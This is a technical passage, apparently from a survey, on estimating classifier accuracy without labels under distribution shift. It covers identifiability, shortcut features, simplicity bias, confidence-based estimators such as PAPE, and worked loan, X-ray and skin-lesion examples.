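In the X-ray example, disease is more probable under label shift than under covariate shift for both kinds of image (55% versus 10% for A, and 96% versus 70% for B). The classifier in the proof would therefore predict that every patient is sick, and its accuracy would be 88% under label shift and 58% under covariate shift.

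The proof picks a classifier for which the two versions disagree, but they agree for some others. If the X-ray classifier had been right on 80% of A and 80% of B at the first hospital, for example, both kinds of shift would give an accuracy of 80%. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the inputs in each class follow a bell curve, and state that covariate shift and label shift imply different errors for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong, because their derivation has a sign error. When the two classes are equally common in the source, the classifier that splits the inputs at the midpoint between the curves has the same error under both shifts. The proposition doesn't depend on this example.

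No single method can therefore be right for every kind of shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that an estimate can be wrong even when the target inputs look exactly like the source inputs. The natural estimate in that case is that accuracy hasn't changed, but the correct labels may be different. For example, if doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, the X-rays stay the same while some of their correct labels change.

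More unlabeled data doesn't help either. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. They construct two targets with identical inputs but different labels, so any rule without target labels must either miss too many true labels on one target or return needlessly large sets on the other. A labeled sample from the target solves this problem. They stress that this is a worst case and that methods without target labels can work well when the shift has a known structure.

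### Assumptions that settle the answer

Covariate shift and label shift are both strong enough to identify accuracy. Under either assumption one can reweight the labeled source samples until they resemble the target, then compute accuracy on them:

$$\text{acc}_T = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\, w \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(x) = y] \,\big]$$

The weight $w$ is $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ under covariate shift and $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ under label shift. In the example, the covariate-shift weights are 0.4 for A images and 1.6 for B images, and the label-shift weights are 0.2 for healthy patients and 2.2 for sick ones.

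The covariate-shift formula also requires every kind of input in the target to occur in the source, because otherwise there are no labeled samples of that kind to reweight. The new subtypes in the BREEDS tests don't meet this condition. For label shift, the classes must produce different enough mixes of inputs to let us work out each class's share from unlabeled data, as in the equation for $q$.

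*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that weaker assumptions can be enough to identify the error. The prevalence may change by a different amount in each group of patients, such as men and women, as long as sick and healthy people within each group still produce the same distribution of inputs. One can then calculate the error by combining the classifier's error rates for each group, taken from the source data, with the new prevalences, which can be estimated without labels.

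Chen and colleagues propose an assumption called sparse joint shift, under which the labels and a few features may change together. Write $x_I$ for the features that may shift and $x_R$ for the rest. The assumption is

$$p_s(x_R \mid x_I, y) = p_t(x_R \mid x_I, y)$$

Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others, but those who leave in a given state look the same as before in every other respect. Label shift is the special case in which no features shift. The target distribution is identifiable if the remaining features differ enough between classes, which can't be guaranteed once more than half of the features are allowed to shift. On real datasets, the method that Chen and colleagues built on this assumption reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard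 approaches. It can't settle the X-ray example, where the kind of image is the only feature, because any change is possible if that feature can shift along with the label.

A hospital therefore needs to know which kinds of shift an estimator is meant for. Li and colleagues, the medical imaging team, write that they mainly consider acquisition shifts, which are changes in how a site produces its images. Good results under these shifts are little evidence that an estimator will work when the link between images and diagnoses changes.

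### Shortcuts

That link often changes because a feature stops predicting the label. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a drain, a tube inserted to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapse, and then it will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A feature that goes with the label in the source data but isn't a reliable sign of it is called a shortcut or a spurious feature. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports a classifier that was overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for patients without one. These opposite errors can cancel on the source data, but they will stop cancelling if the share of patients with a drain changes.

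*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) uses an example to connect shortcuts to identifiability. Two features predict the label on the source data, but only one still predicts it on the target data. No one can tell which one from labeled source data and unlabeled target data, however much they have, because the two possibilities differ only in the target labels.

Some shortcuts do leave a trace in a classifier's confidence, though. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which average thresholded confidence stays accurate while a spurious feature loses its link to the label. The label $y$ is −1 or 1, equally often. There are two features:

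- The reliable feature $x_1$ is spread evenly between $\gamma$ and $c$ when $y = 1$, and between $-c$ and $-\gamma$ when $y = -1$. Its sign always equals the label.
- The spurious feature $x_2$ is −1 or 1. It equals the label with probability $p$ in the source, where $p$ is above 50% and below 100%, and with any probability $p'$ in the target.

A linear classifier computes $z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and predicts the sign of $z$. Its confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-|z|})$, so a threshold on confidence is equivalent to a threshold on $|z|$. The reliable feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy, but Nagarajan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier trained on a limited sample usually also gives the spurious feature some weight. The theorem is that if $w_1$ is positive, the threshold fitted on a large enough source sample gives the correct accuracy for every value of $p'$.

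For example, let $x_1$ lie between 1 and 5 in absolute value, and let the weights be $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$. When the spurious feature matches the label, both terms of $z$ have the right sign, so the prediction is always correct and $|z|$ is at least 3. When the feature doesn't match, the classifier is right only if $|x_1|$ is greater than 2, so it is wrong on a quarter of these inputs.

Suppose that $p$ is 90%. Then one source input in ten is mismatched and a quarter of those are misclassified, so the source error is 2.5%, and 2.5% of source inputs must fall below the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 works. No matched inputs fall below it, since they all have $|z|$ of 3 or more, and mismatched inputs fall below it when $|x_1|$ is between 1.5 and 2.5, which is a quarter of them. Half of the predictions on these inputs are right, but an equal number of wrong predictions, with $|x_1|$ between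 1 and 1.5, lie above the threshold.

Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 20% of the time on the target. Then 80% of inputs are mismatched, and the classifier gets a quarter of those wrong, so the true error is 20%. A quarter of the mismatched inputs also fall below the threshold, so the estimated error is 20% too. The shift changes only the sizes of the two groups, so the same threshold gives the right estimate for any other $p'$. In a simulation of the toy model, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence, the difference of confidences and disagreement between models all gave wrong estimates, which they attribute to the classifier's poor calibration.

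### What the toy model leaves out

The estimate can go wrong when the reliable feature changes too. Suppose $|x_1|$ lies between 1 and 2 on the target instead of between 1 and 5. This could happen if the second hospital saw patients at an earlier stage of a disease, with fainter signs. The model now gets every mismatched input wrong, but only half of them fall below the threshold. With 80% of inputs mismatched, the true accuracy is 20% and the estimate is 60%. Garg and colleagues call this a change of support, where the support is the range of values that occur. Some changes of support do no harm. If the range shrank to between 1 and 3, the model would get half of the mismatched inputs wrong and half would fall below the threshold, so the estimate would still be exact.

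The theorem also requires source inputs on which the spurious feature doesn't match the label. If it matches the label on every source input, the classifier makes no mistakes on the source, and any threshold up to 3 fits the data equally well. On a target with 80% mismatched inputs and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate could then be anything from 20% to 100%, depending on the threshold chosen. Very rare mismatches are nearly as bad. If the spurious feature matches the label 99% of the time, the theorem requires about 88,000 source samples for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.

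Finally, $w_1$ has to be positive. A classifier with $w_1 = 0$ uses only the spurious feature, and $|z|$ is 2 for every input. If the match falls from 90% to 20%, so does accuracy, but half of the outputs are still −2 and half are still 2, so no method that uses only these outputs could detect the drop.

### Simplicity bias

Real networks can nearly ignore the reliable feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find classifiers that use simple features. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class lies to the left of a point and the other to the right, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

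To test this on images, the researchers stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class combined a zero with a car, and images in the other combined a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four network designs reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random ones from either class, the logits hardly changed. One of the designs classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on them alone, so they were not too difficult to learn.

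The bias toward simple features can persist even when they predict less accurately than complex ones. In an artificial dataset where the simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each of several complex features allowed 100%, small networks used only the simple feature and got about 95%. Shah and colleagues warn that methods for detecting distribution shift from a network's logits or softmax outputs may therefore fail. Contradictions between features should lower a network's confidence, but they can't if the network uses only one feature.

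Later work has qualified these results. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found the same reliance on digits in networks with the standard activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers. Their accuracy on the CIFAR-10 part was no better than chance. But other activation functions could lead the networks to favor either part, so the bias isn't an inevitable result of how people train networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the weights of networks trained on the stacked images and found that the networks do learn something from the photographs, even though Shah and colleagues saw no effect on the predictions.

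### The dominoes experiment

Trivedi and colleagues tested whether error estimates stay accurate when the training data contain a shortcut. They stacked CIFAR-10 photographs with digits to make images they call dominoes, and paired each of the ten photograph classes with one digit, such as birds with 2. The photograph determined the correct label, and the digit matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images, depending on the version of the training data. They took a 50-layer ResNet already trained on ImageNet and trained all its weights further on the dominoes.

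The target photographs came from STL10 instead of CIFAR-10. In one target set the digits still matched the photographs, and in the other they were random. The estimates again used confidence, smoothness and agreement scores, with the same thresholding rule for each. The table gives mean absolute errors in points, averaged over three seeds.

| Digit matched in training | Digits on target | Confidence | Smoothness | Agreement |
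|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Matched | 1.8 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| 95% | Random | 3.5 | 24.4 | 12.6 |
| 99% | Matched | 1.4 | 0.6 | 10.2 |
| 99% | Random | 24.9 | 55.7 | 51.3 |
| 100% | Matched | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100% | Random | 79.3 | 87.0 | 84.9 |

The errors in the last row are close to the largest possible. An estimate can't exceed 100%, so an error of 87 points means the true accuracy was at most about 13%. A network that used only the digits would be right only when a random digit happened to match, which is 10% of the time. If accuracy was near that level, the three estimates were roughly 90%, 97% and 95%.

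Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) measured accuracy on the same kind of data in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. After training with perfectly matched digits, a network that started from general features got 98% right when the digits still matched and 27% when they were random. A network trained from scratch got 94% and 11%. If accuracy is 27%, an estimate can be off by at most 73 points, so the networks in the estimation experiment must have relied on the digits even more heavily.

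The rows with matched digits are misleading. As the match rate in training rose from 95% to 100%, the error of the confidence estimate fell from 1.8 points to 0.1 when the digits still matched, but rose from 3.5 to 79.3 when they didn't. A hospital that tested an estimator on shifts that preserve the shortcut would see the smallest errors for the models whose estimates would be most wrong if the shortcut broke.

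### Why the theorem and the experiment are compatible

The threshold keeps working in the toy model when the spurious feature becomes useless, but it fails almost completely in the last row of the experiment. The theorem doesn't cover that row because it requires a classifier that uses the reliable feature and a source sample in which the spurious feature sometimes fails. With perfectly matched digits, the spurious feature never failed in the source sample, and the networks made little use of the photographs. Source accuracy was close to 100%, so the threshold had to lie below nearly all source confidences. Random digits are as easy to read as matched ones, so most target images were above the threshold too.

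The row for 95% is much closer to the theorem's conditions. One training image in 20 had the wrong digit, so a network had to learn something from the photographs to classify those images. In the companion experiments, such a network still got 60% right with random digits. The confidence estimate was off by only 3.5 points and clearly beat agreement, the best score in the tests without digits.

At 99% the source still contains exceptions, but the error was already 25 points. With so few exceptions, the threshold is poorly determined. The toy model's theorem also assumes that nothing changes within the matched and mismatched groups, but in the experiment the photographs changed from CIFAR-10 to STL10 at the same time as the digits became random.

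The identifiability result sets a harder limit. When the digit and the photograph match on every source image, the source data fit two rules equally well: the label follows the photograph, or it follows the digit. If the label had followed the digit on the target images, the networks would have been right nearly every time. An estimate close to 100% would then have been correct, and an estimate of 10% would have been badly wrong. Nothing in the images shows which rule holds, and the experimenters knew because they had made the dataset.

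### Agreement when models share a shortcut

Agreement between networks can't reveal a mistake that they all make. If ten networks use only the digit to classify an image, all ten will label a truck with a 2 above it "bird", so their agreement on that image is perfect and their accuracy is zero. Training from different random starting points doesn't help much, because the digit is the easiest feature to learn from any of them. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still ignored the complex features completely. The argument that disagreement equals error doesn't apply here, because it requires the ensemble to be calibrated on the target data, which this one isn't.

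The same thing happens to the agreement-on-the-line method of Baek and colleagues. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement and accuracy followed almost the same line when there was no spurious feature. Adding a spurious feature bent both into crescent-shaped curves, and the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so the method would systematically overestimate accuracy. Anyone with enough networks to draw the curve could use the bend as a warning.

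Models can share mistakes even when nobody has planted a shortcut, though to a lesser degree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured this on 82,332 test cases in a triage system with two models. Each model got between 19% and 20% of them wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The two models agreed in 57% of the cases that the system got wrong, so disagreement could have flagged fewer than half of its errors.

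### Finding a shortcut before deployment

The way a developer adapts a network strongly affects how much it relies on a shortcut. In the experiments by Trivedi and colleagues with perfectly matched digits, training all the weights gave 27% accuracy on random digits. Training only the last layer gave 77%, and training the last layer first and then the rest gave 75%. The general features from ImageNet evidently contained enough information about the photographs, but training all the weights at once made the network use little of it. The researchers didn't test whether accuracy estimates are also better for the more accurate networks, but the toy model gives some reason to expect this, since those networks do use the reliable feature.

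A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can also look for images from the first hospital in which it fails, such as collapsed lungs without a drain, and measure accuracy on those. This takes no labels from the second hospital. If accuracy is far lower on these images, a confidence-based estimate for a hospital with few drains deserves little trust. If the first hospital has no such images, the developer can't tell from its data whether the classifier recognizes a collapsed lung or only the drain, and the second hospital will have to label some of its own images.

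## Average confidence as a monitor when labels arrive late

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to predict which new loans will end in default, so it can set money aside for them. It learns whether a prediction was right only when the borrower repays the loan or stops paying. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), which tests monitoring methods on Lending Club loans from 2008 to 2018, puts this delay at 12 to 36 months, compared with 30 to 180 days for fraud. If the classifier's accuracy drops in January, the bank may keep lending for another year before it has the labels to detect the drop.

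In the meantime, the bank could watch for changes in the applications, such as larger loans or younger borrowers. This requires no labels, but as the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out, the changes it detects may not affect the model's performance. The bank also can't convert a rise in the average loan into a change in accuracy. Average confidence gives an estimate of accuracy, and the bank can compute it on the day it makes the loans. But a monitor works with small batches, perhaps a few hundred loans a week, so random error matters more than in tests on whole datasets.

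### When average confidence is right

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) works out when such a monitor can be trusted. Two of the four researchers work for NannyML, a company whose monitoring software includes the method. The company therefore has an interest in good results, though anyone can check the mathematics.

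The theory requires the classifier to be calibrated on the target data, which here means this week's loans and not just the old ones. It also requires the loans to be independent of one another, which they would not be if a factory closure put many borrowers in one town out of work.

Let $Z_i$ be the classifier's confidence in its prediction for loan $i$, and let $n$ be the number of loans in the batch. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many batches equals the true accuracy. The expected confidence of a calibrated classifier equals its accuracy, so

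$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\text{acc}}\big] = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[Z_i] = \text{acc}$$

An estimator is consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to the true accuracy as the batch grows. To prove this, it is enough to show that the variance goes to zero. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and averaging $n$ independent numbers divides the variance by $n$:

$$\text{Var}\big(\widehat{\text{acc}}\big) = \frac{\text{Var}(Z)}{n} \le \frac{1}{4n}$$

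With 500 loans, the standard deviation of the estimate is therefore at most 2.2 points. The first equation doesn't assume independence, so the estimate is still right on average if many borrowers lose their jobs together. In that case, however, a large batch no longer guarantees that the estimate is close.

### An interval for five loans

Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy on a particular batch depends partly on luck. Suppose it gives five loans default probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and predicts default whenever the probability is above 50%. It predicts default for the first three loans and repayment for the other two, with confidences of 90%, 80%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The estimated accuracy is the average of these, 78%. The true accuracy on five loans must be a multiple of 20%, so it can't equal the estimate.

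Under the two assumptions, each prediction is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "right" with probability $Z_i$. The number of correct predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent tosses of coins with different biases. For instance, the probability that all five predictions are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 27.2%. The full distribution is:

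| Correct predictions | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6% | 5.8% | 23.7% | 42.7% | 27.2% |

The accuracy is between 60% and 100% with 94% probability, so a 95% interval has to extend down to 40%, which is too wide to be useful. With 500 loans in the same proportions, the 95% interval is about 74.5% to 81.5%.

In a follow-up paper, *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (2025), Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, much the same team, tested such intervals in a simulation. They drew random confidences and then drew each label with the probability its confidence implied, so the classifier was calibrated by construction. In 10,000 trials for each batch size, the 90% and 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, or slightly more often.

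The interval accounts for sampling error but not for miscalibration, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the estimate is correct. If the bank's classifier is right on only 70% of loans while its confidence averages 78%, the interval for 500 loans excludes the true accuracy. More data makes this worse, because the interval for 50,000 loans is ten times narrower and still centers on 78%.

### Expected confusion matrices

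A bank also needs more than accuracy. If 5% of its loans default, a model that always predicts repayment is 95% accurate but finds no defaults. The usual alternatives are precision, the share of predicted defaults that occur; recall, the share of actual defaults that the model predicts; and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. All of these can be calculated from the confusion matrix, which counts true and false positives (TP and FP) and true and false negatives (TN and FN), where a positive is a default.

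Calibrated probabilities are enough to compute the expected value of each count. If a loan has a default probability $s_i$ and the classifier predicts default, the loan adds $s_i$ to the expected true positives and $1 - s_i$ to the expected false positives. If the classifier predicts repayment, it adds $s_i$ to the false negatives and $1 - s_i$ to the true negatives. Kivimäki and colleagues call the method confidence-based performance estimation. For the five loans it gives

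| | Predicted default | Predicted repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default | TP: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 | FN: 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Actual repayment | FP: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 | TN: 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 |

The estimated metrics are then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{2.3}{2.3 + 0.7} = 77\%$$

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{2.3}{2.3 + 0.4} = 85\%$$

$$\text{F1} \approx \frac{2 \times 2.3}{2 \times 2.3 + 0.7 + 0.4} = 81\%$$

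and the accuracy is (2.3 + 1.6)/5, or 78% as before.

The formula for precision is exact because the number of predicted defaults is known to be three. The formulas for recall and F1 are approximate because the number of actual defaults is uncertain, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The exact calculation averages recall over every possible pair of true-positive and false-negative counts, weighting each pair by the product of the two counts' probabilities. This gives an expected recall of 87% for the five loans and, when applied to F1, an expected value of 79%. The approximation error soon becomes negligible as batches grow, averaging less than 0.1 points in simulations with batches of 100. The full calculation also gives an interval for each metric.

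The same paper tested the method on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables of records with labeled, shifted test sets. For each dataset, the researchers trained XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and estimated its performance on 1,000 random batches of 500. On source data, the errors were below half a point for accuracy and at most two points for the other metrics. On shifted data they were sometimes much larger. All figures are percentages or points:

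| Shifted data | Calibration error | True accuracy | Accuracy off by | Precision off by | Recall off by | F1 off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 31.9 | 58.6 | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 26.2 |
| College Scorecard | 3.5 | 87.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Diabetes | 3.9 | 83.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Food stamps | 2.0 | 82.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hospital readmission | 4.1 | 62.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
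| Hypertension | 14.8 | 60.4 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Income | 5.7 | 81.3 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Unemployment | 0.1 | 96.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The paper calls these errors mean absolute errors, but many are far too small for that, given how much the errors varied between batches. They appear to be the bias that remains after errors in opposite directions cancel over the 1,000 batches. The estimate for a single batch can be much further off. For recall on the unemployment data, the bias was 0.7 points but the margin was 15 points either way, because a batch of 500 contained only about 26 positives.

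On ASSISTments, a dataset of students' answers in an online tutoring system, the estimated accuracy was about 90% when the true accuracy was 59%. With 500 predictions, a 95% interval around 90% extends less than three points in either direction, so the true accuracy would fall far outside it. On the hypertension data, the estimated F1 was almost exactly right, but only because the errors in the estimates of precision and recall had opposite signs and canceled.

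### Recalibrating for the target data

The errors in the table come from calibration that did not survive the shift. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to restore it for each new batch. Their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), assumes covariate shift, so borrowers with the same characteristics must default as often as before. It has five steps:

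1. Collect $n_S$ labeled source samples and $n_T$ unlabeled target samples.
2. Train a second classifier $h$ to tell them apart, so that $h(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ came from the target data.
3. Give each source sample the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T} \cdot \frac{h(x)}{1 - h(x)}$$

4. Fit a calibration function to the source samples using these weights. It takes the monitored model's score and returns the probability of a positive label.
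5. Apply this function to the scores of the target samples and compute the expected confusion matrix.

The weight estimates how much more common an input is in the target data than in the source data. Suppose the bank's classifier gives every borrower a 20% probability of default. Half of the old borrowers were employees, 10% of whom defaulted, and half were self-employed, 30% of whom defaulted, so the 20% score is calibrated on the old loans. In the new batch, 90% of borrowers are self-employed.

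With equally many old and new loans, there are 90 new self-employed borrowers for every 50 old ones, so $h$ is 90/140, or 64%, and their weight is 1.8. For employees, $h$ is 10/60 and the weight is 0.2. The weighted default rate among the old loans is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 30\% = 28\%$$

The calibration function now turns a score of 20% into 28%. The classifier still predicts repayment for everyone, but its estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, which is correct if the default rate within each group has stayed the same. Plain average confidence would have stayed at 80% because the scores did not change. PAPE does not change the monitored model or its predictions.

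Importance weighting, an older method, estimates accuracy directly as a weighted average over the source samples, without a calibration function. In the example, it also gives 72%. A few source samples with very large weights can dominate this average and make it erratic. PAPE instead averages probabilities over the target samples, which smooths out some of the noise. Białek and colleagues prove that when there is no shift, PAPE's variance is never higher than that of importance weighting. The proof assumes exact calibration, but the calibration function is estimated from the same limited labels, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

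### Tests on census data

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census records from all 50 states, using five prediction tasks, such as whether a person has a job or an income above a certain level. They trained five types of model on data from 2015, used data from 2016 as the labeled source data, and split data from 2017 and 2018 into batches of 2,000 people. After they removed small datasets and models worse than chance, 959 combinations of dataset and model remained, with 36,557 batches.

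They divided each error by the standard error, which is how much the metric varies between random batches of 2,000 drawn from the 2016 data. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 points. Even if performance never changed, an estimate that assumes no change would be off by about 0.8 standard errors because of random variation. AUROC in the table is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

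| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Optimal transport | 2.10 | – | – |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences, with regression | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Confidence-based estimation, ordinary calibration | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
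| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

(Reverse testing trains a new model on the target data with the old model's predictions as labels, then measures its performance on the source data. Optimal transport estimates the error from how far the model's scores are from the mix of labels in the source data.)

PAPE had the smallest error on every metric, but for accuracy it improved on ordinary calibration by only about a tenth of a standard error, or 0.1 points for a typical model. The benefit was larger in batches where performance had changed a lot, which are the ones a monitor has to catch. When performance had changed by no more than two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough. The AUROC and F1 comparisons are somewhat unfair to the threshold and difference methods, which were designed to estimate only accuracy.

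In one test on employment in California, every method also became less accurate as the batches shrank from 5,000 people to 100, and importance weighting's accuracy fell the most.

On eight TableShift datasets, where the shifts need not be covariate shifts, every method except reverse testing estimated accuracy with a larger error than on the census data. PAPE was still the best method tested, off by 1.52 standard errors, compared with 1.59 for importance weighting and 1.79 for ordinary calibration. But its recalibration removed only a small part of the error.

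PAPE can't reweight source samples that don't exist, such as old student loans at a bank that has just started lending to students. With many input features, it also becomes hard to estimate how common each kind of input is, so PAPE works best on tables with few columns and is poorly suited to images. Other methods that correct for a shift can also miss large changes. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) tested estimators on linear models under covariate shifts that affect only a few features. Its own method had a detection power of 0.85, where 1 would mean catching every change, while the others reached about 0.14.

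### No single best estimator

Kivimäki and colleagues compared confidence-based estimators and found that the best choice depends heavily on the case. Average thresholded confidence had beaten average confidence in all 20 of the original tests by Garg and colleagues, which were mostly on images, but in the census tests it was barely better than assuming that accuracy had not changed. One possible reason is that deep image networks become very overconfident under shift, which harms average confidence much more than a threshold. On census records, a recalibrated model may stay calibrated enough for the plain average to work well. A bank can find out which estimator suits its data by testing several on past loans whose outcomes it knows.

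### When the same borrowers default more often

No estimator in the census tests can account for concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose the bank makes 500 loans with a default probability of 10% each. The estimated accuracy is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%. Then a recession doubles the default rate without changing the applications or scores. The true accuracy falls to 80%, but the estimate and its interval stay the same. PAPE doesn't help because its second classifier can't separate old loans from new ones and gives them all a weight of about 1.

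*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that confidence-based estimation is therefore circular. It depends on calibration, which this kind of change destroys, so it becomes unreliable when a bank most needs it, and its estimates are typically too high. Kivimäki and colleagues accept that no guarantee is possible here and cite the identifiability result of Garg and colleagues. The criticism is weaker for covariate shift, where recalibration can restore the estimate. If defaults become more common, predictions of default are right more often, so the estimated precision is too low. But the estimated accuracy will usually be too high, because most predictions in a loan portfolio are of repayment.

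Late labels make the problem worse. The newest loans with known outcomes may be a year old or more, so the bank calibrates its model on data from the economy of that time. Once the labels arrive, the bank can check its old estimates against the true accuracy, which a hospital that never collects labels cannot do. If the estimates were accurate through an earlier downturn, the bank has some reason to trust them in the next one. It has no such record for a new type of fraud, and Kivimäki and colleagues name fraud detection as a typical case in which the relation changes, because criminals adapt.

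### Clinical metrics on chest X-rays

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), an independent group at the University of Bern, tested the expected confusion matrix on three large public collections of chest X-rays. On each collection they trained separate classifiers for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a collapsed lung. They then tested each classifier on held-out images from the same collection and on the other two collections.

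They also extended average thresholded confidence to the confusion matrix, with a separate threshold for each predicted class, as Li and colleagues, the medical imaging team, had used for accuracy. On the target data, the share of positive predictions above their threshold estimates the precision, and the share of negative predictions above theirs estimates how many of those are right. Together the two shares fill in the whole matrix. The difference of confidences can be split in the same way. The table gives mean absolute errors in points on the other collections:

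| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based estimation | 6.4 | 12.4 | 47.6 | 31.4 |
| Single threshold for each metric | 6.4 | 16.0 | 23.6 | 25.4 |
| Separate thresholds | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 6.8 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 20.1 |
| Separate differences | 3.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 14.6 |

The precision estimate from plain confidence was too inaccurate to use, even without the shift. On images from the same collection, it was off by 47.1 points, while the accuracy estimate was off by only 2.4. This can happen when a model makes few positive predictions. Suppose a classifier flags 40 of 1,000 X-rays with an average confidence of 85%, but only 16 of those patients are sick. The method estimates 34 true positives, so its precision estimate is 45 points too high, but the 18 missing true positives add just 1.8 points to the error in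 its accuracy estimate. A hospital that checked only the accuracy estimate would miss the problem with precision.

The theory requires calibrated scores, and these were not calibrated. Flühmann and colleagues also tried calibrating them with temperature scaling, or with a separate temperature for each class, but the estimates did not improve consistently. Separate thresholds did best overall, although a 15-point error in precision is still large for a clinic that wants to know how many of its alarms are false.

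In another experiment, the researchers added white bars to the images so that the bars coincided with fluid around the lungs in 80% of the training data. They then varied this share in the test data from 100% down to zero. All the methods detected the drop in performance but underestimated it, and the threshold methods came closest. When the bars coincided with fluid more often than in training, the estimates of performance were too low.

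Changes in disease prevalence caused more trouble. In the original data, 38% of patients had fluid around the lungs, and the researchers varied this share from 5% to 95%. Once it moved away from 38%, every method estimated at least some metrics poorly. Methods that estimate the whole confusion matrix did better on precision and F1, which depend on prevalence, while those that apply one threshold or difference directly to each metric did better on recall, which doesn't. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend combining these estimates with a method that detects and identifies the shift. A hospital that knows its prevalence has changed could then correct the calibration before estimating precision.

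## Medical images and rare classes

One collection of skin photographs that Li and colleagues used in their tests contains 4,331 ordinary moles and 34 melanomas. A model that labeled every image a mole would be 99.2% accurate and miss every melanoma. A clinic looking for a rare disease therefore needs estimates of other metrics, and these can be wrong even when the accuracy estimate is right.

### Errors that cancel

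Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 skin photographs into moles and melanomas, with these results:

| Predicted class | Images | Average confidence | Correct, estimated | Correct, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 900 | 99% | 891 | 855 |
| Melanoma | 100 | 60% | 60 | 96 |
| Both | 1,000 | 95.1% | 951 | 951 |

The estimated and true accuracy are both 95.1%, but the classifier is four points overconfident when it predicts a mole and 36 points underconfident when it predicts a melanoma. The 45 wrong mole predictions are missed melanomas, so the classifier finds 96 of 141 melanomas, a recall of 68% (doctors usually call this sensitivity). The expected confusion matrix has 60 melanomas found and nine missed, which gives an estimated recall of 87%. Choosing one temperature to make average confidence equal accuracy doesn't help, because the two are already equal.

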